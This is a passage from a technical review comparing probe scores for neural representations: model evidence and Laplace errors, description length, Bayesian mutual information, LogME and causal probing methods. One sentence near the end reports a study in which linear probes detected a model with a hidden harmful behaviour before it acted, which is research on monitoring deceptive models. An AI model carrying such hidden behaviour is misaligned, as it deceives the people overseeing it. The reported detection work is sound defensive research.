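They found the same sensitivity in 25 convolutional and residual image classifiers. With a fixed weight decay of 100, networks with higher evidence tended to have higher test accuracy. The correlation was negative at 0.1 and more negative at 0.001, although the weight decay had little effect on accuracy. Learning the weight decay made the correlation positive again, and it was stronger when each layer had its own value. With a single learned value for the whole network, the correlation was still negative among the convolutional networks alone.

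This is less of a problem for the 28-task study, which learned one value per layer.

#### The conditional marginal likelihood

As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose leaving out the early predictions. The *conditional log marginal likelihood* takes the running sum of predictions that makes up the log evidence and keeps only the terms from the $m$-th label onwards:

$$\sum_{n=m}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}, h, P)$$

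The conditional score depends on the order of the labels, so one averages it over many random orders. In the wave example, Lotfi and colleagues conditioned on 85 of the 100 points, and the score then favoured the nine-frequency model. Among the image networks, the score correlated positively with test accuracy at both high and low weight decay. The main exceptions were the largest convolutional networks, which were accurate but overconfident. The conditional score is also easier to estimate by sampling, because weights drawn after conditioning on some labels are far more likely to fit the rest than weights drawn from the prior.

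For probing, though, the early predictions are much of what we want to measure. In the eight-label example with the matching feature, the odds in favour of the probe that uses the feature fall from 25:1 to 7.6:1 if we condition on four of the labels, two for each feature value. The feature is as useful as before, but the conditional score leaves out the first four predictions. Leaving out early predictions would also help Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM, which was weak mainly when labels were scarce.

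Softmax probes also avoid one of the problems that Lotfi and colleagues describe. Lotfi and colleagues show that a model can learn faster than another and still have lower evidence, because the two may start from different predictions for the first label. A softmax probe whose weights have the same zero-centred prior for every label gives each of $K$ labels a probability of exactly $1/K$ before it has seen any data, whatever the representation or number of hidden layers. All the candidates therefore start from the same score, and any difference in evidence comes from how they learn.

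The full evidence is the better score for judging which representation makes a task easier to learn. A researcher who wants to build the best possible tagger from all the available labels will find the conditional score or a plain test set more useful, because the full evidence also counts early predictions, which don't matter for that goal.

#### Evidence in favour of the score

Immer, Bauer and colleagues provide the main empirical support for using the evidence to choose between neural networks. On each of three data sets, they trained about 40 image classifiers of different sizes, with one learned weight decay per layer, and ranked them by evidence and by test accuracy. The rank correlation was 97% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs, and 69% on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. They think the FashionMNIST figure is lower because a much smaller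 network often had higher evidence than a slightly more accurate one.

The 97% is probably too high for probing. The CIFAR networks ranged from 1 to 110 in depth and from 2 to 64 in width, so many of the pairs must have been easy to order. Someone comparing two good representations is more likely to find them close in quality, like the pairs on FashionMNIST.

Another of their experiments used networks closer in size to a probe, with a single hidden layer of 50 units, on eight small regression data sets. Networks whose weight decay was learned from the evidence predicted test data as well as or better than cross-validated networks on six of the eight. They did much worse on a data set about yachts, where the test negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 5.89 with the full Gauss-Newton matrix and 1.48 with the Kronecker-factored version, compared with 1.01 for the best cross-validated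 network. The yacht data set has only about 300 examples, roughly as many as CommitmentBank.

#### Overfitting the evidence itself

Tuning too much of the prior can also overfit the evidence. Lotfi and colleagues used a small neural network to set the mean of a Gaussian process and trained that network to raise the evidence. The evidence improved, but the model made confident but wrong predictions outside the range of its training data.

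In the generalisation bounds that Lotfi and colleagues discuss, comparing $k$ fixed models adds only $\log k$ to the complexity penalty, which is 1.1 for the three architectures in the 28-task study. These bounds do not cover weight decays tuned by gradient steps, but a probe with two hidden layers has only three to tune, which leaves little room for overfitting. The experiment with a separate decay for every weight tuned thousands, so its scores need checking against held-out data.

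### Errors in the Laplace estimate

Lotfi and colleagues also object to Laplace's method because it measures only one peak of the posterior. In their example, each observation is $\sin(w)$ plus noise with a variance of 1, and the prior for $w$ is uniform between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. The sine function repeats every $2\pi$, so the posterior has many equally high peaks. Raising $\alpha$ from $\pi$ to $10\pi$ divides the prior density by ten but includes ten times as many peaks, so the true evidence doesn't change. Laplace's method still measures only one peak, so its estimate falls to a tenth of what it was.

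This objection doesn't apply to linear softmax probes, whose posterior has only one peak under weight decay. It does apply to MLPs. Swapping two hidden units leaves an MLP's predictions unchanged, and with tanh units so does flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit. A layer of 100 tanh units therefore has $100! \times 2^{100}$ equivalent settings for any one solution. If these peaks are well separated, the Laplace estimate of the log evidence is too low by

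$$\log(100! \times 2^{100}) \approx 433$$

and by twice that for two hidden layers. This is 0.043 per example with 10,000 examples, but 0.17 with the roughly 2,500 in RTE, where the whole distance from the random baseline to a perfect score is 0.69. The real error is smaller if the probe leaves some hidden units unused, because their peaks then overlap.

The Kronecker-factored approximation can add a second error in the same direction. For a two-label task with 2,500 examples, the Gauss-Newton matrix has curvature in at most 2,500 directions, one per example. The Kronecker-factored version can spread a similar total over all 76,900 first-layer weights of an MLP with 768 inputs and 100 hidden units, which raises the penalty. For example, a total curvature of 100 times the weight decay adds 2.3 to the penalty if it lies in one direction, but 27 if it is divided equally among 50 directions.

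Both errors bias the scores against neural probes, especially on small data sets. They largely cancel when two representations do best with the same architecture, as may often be the case for fastText and BERT on the word tasks, but not when one does best with a linear probe and the other with an MLP. They could also have helped the linear probe win for every representation on RTE and, to a lesser extent, on BoolQ, which has about 9,400 training examples. Before concluding that a task needs only a linear probe, a researcher should compare the held-out log-likelihood of the linear and one-layer probes. If the one-layer probe is clearly better on held-out data but has lower estimated evidence, error in the Laplace estimate is a likely cause.

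## Choosing between model evidence and other probe scores

Researchers who distrust the Laplace estimate can measure nearly the same quantity by training ordinary probes. Voita and Titov (2020) proposed one such score, the *description length* of the labels in bits, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Other scores are better for other questions, such as which model to fine-tune, and some questions can't be answered with a probe score alone.

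### Which representation makes a task easier to learn

Suppose Alice has the vectors and the labels, and Bob has only the vectors. If both have the same trained probe, Alice can send the labels in about $-\sum_n \log_2 p(y_n \mid h_n)$ bits, which is the probe's cross-entropy loss in bits. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to give him one. Voita and Titov calculate this total in two ways.

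In the *online code*, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a small first block of labels with a code that treats all $K$ labels as equally likely. She and Bob then each train the same probe on that block, from the same random seed, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels:

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{n=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p(y_n \mid h_n, \theta_i)$$

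Here $S$ is the number of blocks, $t_i$ is the number of labels Bob has after block $i$, and $\theta_i$ are the weights trained on them. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, and so on, roughly doubling each time up to 50% and 100% of the data. The ten training sets together are about as large as the full data set, so with the same number of epochs, the whole calculation takes about as long as training one probe on all the data.

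In the *variational code*, Alice does send the probe, but imprecisely. She sends a distribution $\beta$ over the weights instead of exact values, and pays for how far $\beta$ departs from a prior $\alpha$:

$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_n \log_2 p(y_n \mid h_n, \theta)$$

A weight that can vary without harming the predictions takes few bits to send. Training minimises the total code length, and the prior that Voita and Titov chose also prunes hidden units that are unnecessary for the task.

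They tried both codes on ELMo with part-of-speech tags and with the arbitrary labels of Hewitt and Liang's control task. The probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 is ELMo's embedding layer, which ignores context. Each cell gives the real task first and the control task second. Code lengths are in thousands of bits (kbits).

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
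| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the arbitrary labels than on the real tags, so its selectivity is negative. But the online code is longer for the arbitrary labels, at 302 kbits compared with 173 for the real tags. Layer 0 preserves word identity, so a large probe can memorise most of the arbitrary mapping, but it needs many examples to do so, and its mistakes along the way lengthen the code. Pruning also left a larger probe for the arbitrary labels. On layer 1, the variational probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the arbitrary ones.

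Code length was also more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov changed the random seed, layers 1 and 2 switched order in accuracy, but the two layers' code lengths stayed well apart. They also tried ten probe sizes on layer 0. Accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real one for eight of the ten sizes, but the control task never had the shorter code length.

The two codes can still disagree. Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the embedding layer. On coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the online code for layer 2 was 55 kbits with the trained network and 65 with the random one. The variational code was 56.8 kbits with the trained network and 54.3 with the random one, which puts the random network slightly ahead.

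The online code is the better default because it works with a standard probe and assumes nothing about the shape of the posterior. It is harder to use on small data sets. A first block of 0.1% of the data would be less than one of CommitmentBank's 250 examples, so the block has to be larger, and the result can depend on which examples come early. Averaging over several random orders reduces this dependence.

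### When description length equals the negative log evidence

Immer and colleagues say that description length is equivalent to the evidence when the probe is a probabilistic model. This is true of an ideal code, but the codes that Voita and Titov computed only approximate one.

For the variational code, the gap has a simple form:

$$L^{\text{var}} = -\log_2 p(y \mid h, P) + \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \text{posterior})$$

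The last term is never negative, so the code is at least as long as the negative log evidence under the same prior. The two are equal only if $\beta$ is the exact posterior. Voita and Titov's $\beta$ treats the weights as independent, which they rarely are in the exact posterior.

The online code length equals the negative log evidence if the probe predicts one label at a time, makes its first prediction from the prior, and averages each later prediction over the posterior given the labels already seen. The evidence is the product of the probabilities these predictions assign to the correct labels, and its negative base-2 logarithm is the code length in bits. Voita and Titov instead used large blocks of labels and trained a single set of weights for each block.

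In the eight-label example, probe B with the matching feature has evidence of 1/25, so its negative log evidence is 4.64 bits. Suppose Alice sends four labels at one bit each, two for each feature value, and then predicts the other four from those. If she averages over the posterior, each remaining label gets a probability of 3/4 and the total is 5.66 bits. If she uses only the best-fitting rates, each gets a probability of 1 and the total is 4 bits. A single exception among the last four labels would make that second code infinitely long. Real probes rarely become so certain, but an online code can still be longer or shorter than the negative log evidence.

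Dividing a code length by the number of labels, multiplying by 0.693 and changing the sign puts it on the scale of the earlier scores. ELMo's layer 1 had a code length of 96 kbits for about 950,000 tags, which converts to −0.07 per example.

The larger difference between the two papers is in how they use their scores. Voita and Titov gave every representation the same probe and showed that the choice of probe mattered little in their experiments. Immer and colleagues compare representations using the best probe for each. A researcher could do the same with the online code by computing it for a linear probe and for MLPs with one and two hidden layers, then keeping the shortest code for each representation. Alice would then have to tell Bob which of the three probes she used, which adds only 1.6 bits.

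This version needs no Hessian, so it avoids the errors in the Laplace estimate that count against neural probes. It is a good check when a linear probe scores best for one representation and an MLP scores best for another. But the weight decay has to be chosen from a short list or tuned on the labels already sent, whereas Immer and colleagues learn it during training. Tuning on a separate development set, as Voita and Titov did to decide when to stop training, strictly requires Bob to have those labels too.

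### How the ranking changes with more labels or a larger probe

Evidence and description length each add up performance over all amounts of data, so they can hide a case where one representation is better with 200 labels and another with 200,000. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, plot the whole curve instead. Their *Bayesian mutual information* is the amount by which a representation $R$ lowers the expected loss of a learner that has already seen $N$ labelled examples, $d_N$:

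$$I(R \to T \mid d_N) = H(T \mid d_N) - H(T \mid R, d_N)$$

Each $H$ is the expected loss of the learner's current predictions on new data, without the representation and with it. Unlike ordinary mutual information, Bayesian mutual information can be negative. With very little data, predictions from BERT's long vectors were worse than predictions from label frequencies alone. With plenty of English data, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, was the most informative. Averaged over data sets, the log evidence for a model that uses the representation, minus that for a model that uses only label frequencies, equals the sum of the Bayesian mutual information at every data size from 0 to $N-1$, which is roughly the area under this curve.

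Pareto probing, which plots accuracy against probe complexity, is more useful for finding out how large a probe the task needs. Immer and colleagues consider it the closest approach to their own because it also compares representations across many probes, in its case by the area under the curve. But the researcher must first choose a measure of complexity, and the ranking of representations can depend on that choice.

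### Which pre-trained model to fine-tune

Someone who wants to fine-tune one of twenty available models needs a fast score more than a precise one. You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, proposed using the evidence for a linear regression on each model's frozen vectors. With Gaussian noise, the integral over the weights has an exact solution:

$$\log p(y \mid F) = \frac{n}{2}\log\frac{\beta}{2\pi} + \frac{D}{2}\log\alpha - \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert Fm - y\rVert^2 - \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert m\rVert^2 - \frac12\log\lvert A\rvert$$

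Here $F$ is the matrix of $n$ vectors with $D$ entries each, $\alpha$ is the weight decay, and $\beta$ is the noise precision (both Greek letters had other meanings in the variational code). The best weights are $m = \beta A^{-1}F^\top y$, where $A = \alpha I + \beta F^\top F$. The terms of the formula correspond to those of the Laplace estimate. The algorithm alternates between computing $m$ and updating $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and usually converges within three rounds. LogME is the resulting maximum divided by $n$.

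Because class labels are not numbers, LogME (You et al.) turns $K$ classes into $K$ columns of zeros and ones, runs a regression on each column, and averages the scores. The average is not the log probability of the labels, which can't exceed zero. On a set of aircraft photographs, for example, LogME ranged from 0.934 to 0.950. LogME values are therefore comparable only between models on the same labelled data, and never with the evidence of a softmax probe. LogME also uses a linear probe for every model, which puts a representation at a disadvantage if its information is easier to extract with hidden layers.

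Kaichao You and colleagues tested LogME by comparing its ranking of models with their ranking by accuracy after fine-tuning. They measured agreement with a version of Kendall's $\tau$ that gives more weight to the best models, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones. For ten image models on nine data sets, the lowest correlation was about 0.5 and most were 0.7 or 0.8. On seven language tasks with up to eight models each, LogME ranked the models perfectly on three. For one of these tasks, fine-tuning a single model with a search over settings took 100,200 seconds, while LogME took 1,157, including 1,130 to compute the vectors.

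Those language results relied on accuracies published by others. Bassignana, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence > Intuition*, ran a controlled test with seven language models on ten tasks. They varied how they combined word vectors into a sentence vector and whether they fine-tuned the whole model or only a small network on top, which gave 32 comparisons. LogME correlated positively with final performance in 30 of them.

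The headline figure for LogME is that the model it ranks higher is the better choice 71% of the time. This figure comes from the 20 of the 32 comparisons where the weighted $\tau$ was above 0.41. A $\tau$ of 0.41 corresponds to ordering about 71% of pairs correctly, so 71% is roughly a minimum for those 20 comparisons, and the other 12 did worse. Still, 12 language-processing practitioners who ranked the same models from experience got negative correlations three times as often as LogME did.

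The 28-task study kept every model frozen, so it did not cover fine-tuned models. In Bassignana and colleagues' test, LogME predicted performance well when the model stayed frozen and less well after full fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the vectors that LogME scored. Evidence from frozen vectors is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist models for fine-tuning, but the final choice should come from fine-tuning the few best candidates.

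### What a model extrapolates from a few examples

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a different method, called an "inductive bias probe". It tests a hypothesis about what a foundation model (a pre-trained model that people adapt to new tasks) has learned, for example that a model of planetary orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics. Vafa and colleagues generate many small data sets whose outputs depend only on the state that the hypothesis describes, such as the planets' masses, positions and velocities. They fine-tune the model separately on each data set and compare its predictions for new inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the model should treat inputs with the same state alike and inputs with different states differently.

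Their orbit model predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. After fine-tuning it to predict gravitational force, they searched for the formula that best described its predictions in five samples of solar systems. They found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended only on a planet's mass and not on its distance from the sun. A comparison model with access to the true state gave Newton's law every time.

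Immer and colleagues measure how much a fixed set of vectors helps a new probe learn one labelled task, whereas Vafa and colleagues test what the whole model tends to learn when its own weights can change. The latter test requires a precise hypothesis about the underlying state and many fine-tuning runs, which are easier to arrange for orbits or board games than for English. High model evidence for a property doesn't imply a good result on that test, because the vectors can make the property easy to predict even if the fine-tuned model generalises in some other way.

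### Where a bias comes from

*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) objects that Immer and colleagues reduce inductive bias to a single number, which can't be used to test competing explanations of how the bias arises. For example, one can't tell from FastText's higher evidence in Turkish whether its treatment of word parts or its training on one language is responsible.

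The objection holds for a single score, but comparing scores can test explanations. If a BERT model trained only on Turkish matched fastText, multilingual training would be the likely cause of the gap between multilingual BERT and fastText. Such comparisons require models that differ in only one respect, and researchers may have to train them.

Rudoler and colleagues' own method estimates the penalty that a training procedure implicitly adds to the loss. They look for a penalty whose gradient cancels the loss gradient at the trained weights. The method recovered known penalties in simple models but had trouble with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. When they replaced dropout with the weight penalty they had estimated from it, median test accuracy was 97.85%, almost the same as with no penalty (97.86%) and below the 98.35% with dropout. Because the method explains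 the effects of a training procedure, it also can't replace a comparison of finished representations.

A related question is whether the language model learned a property or the probe did. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) studied a model trained on programs that move a robot around a grid. They probed its vectors for the robot's intermediate positions, then for the positions the same programs would produce if the commands had different meanings. If the alternative meanings are at least as easy to learn, higher accuracy on the real ones is evidence that the model learned them in training. Like a control task, this method needs a suitable alternative set of labels, which is hard to define for part of speech.

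### Whether the model uses the property

None of the probe scores, including model evidence, can show that a model uses a property when it produces its output. They measure how well a new classifier can predict the property from the vectors, and the model's later layers may not use the information that the classifier relies on.

To test for use, researchers have to change the vectors and observe the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe two such methods. *Amnesic probing* removes the direction $w$ that a linear probe has learned from a vector $h$:

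$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If the model then performs worse, it probably relied on something along that direction. If performance doesn't change, the model may still use the property, since it could store the same information elsewhere. *Activation patching* copies the relevant part of a vector from an input that has the property to one that lacks it, to test whether the output shifts accordingly.

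Causal tests can also mislead if the mapping between the vectors and the property is too flexible. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues about causal abstraction, a method that matches the variables of a proposed algorithm to parts of a network. A complex enough mapping can match the algorithm to almost any network, even one with random weights. A probe's high evidence score doesn't rule this out, because the score is based on label predictions, not the effects of interventions.

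Some applications of probing don't require the model to use the probed property. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which linear probes detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when a model with a hidden harmful behaviour was about to show it. For a detector like this, performance on realistic held-out data is the right score, and model evidence adds little.

### What researchers do now

Barez and colleagues advise researchers to use the simplest adequate probe, compare it with probes on random representations and control tasks, and consider using description length to weigh accuracy against complexity. They also recommend repeating the analysis with different seeds and data splits, and warn against treating a probe's low accuracy as proof that a property is absent. They advise extra caution when a linear probe fails but an MLP succeeds.

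The survey's position is more conservative than the approach of Immer and colleagues, who found that pre-trained vectors usually did best with hidden layers in the probe on the word and arc tasks. The two are compatible, though, because the survey allows a more complex probe when there is a justification for it, and higher evidence or a shorter code for the MLP would be one.

The survey's discussion of probing does not mention model evidence. Two 2023 papers cite the idea, but neither computes model evidence or studies a current large language model. *Rethinking the Construction of Effective Metrics* (Li, Yin and Lin, 2023) discusses Immer and colleagues' framework as earlier work but builds a different probe, which looks for the tree structure of sentences in BERT-large. *Probing Graph Representations* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski, 2023) uses Bayesian mutual information to study neural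 networks for molecules, and finds that untrained networks held as much information about some chemical properties as trained ones.

Computing time is probably not the main obstacle to using model evidence on current models. The language model processes each text only once, and a linear probe for two labels on vectors with 4,096 entries has about 8,200 weights, compared with 35,000 for the part-of-speech probe on BERT. Description length is easier to adopt than model evidence because it needs no Hessian and works with existing probing code.
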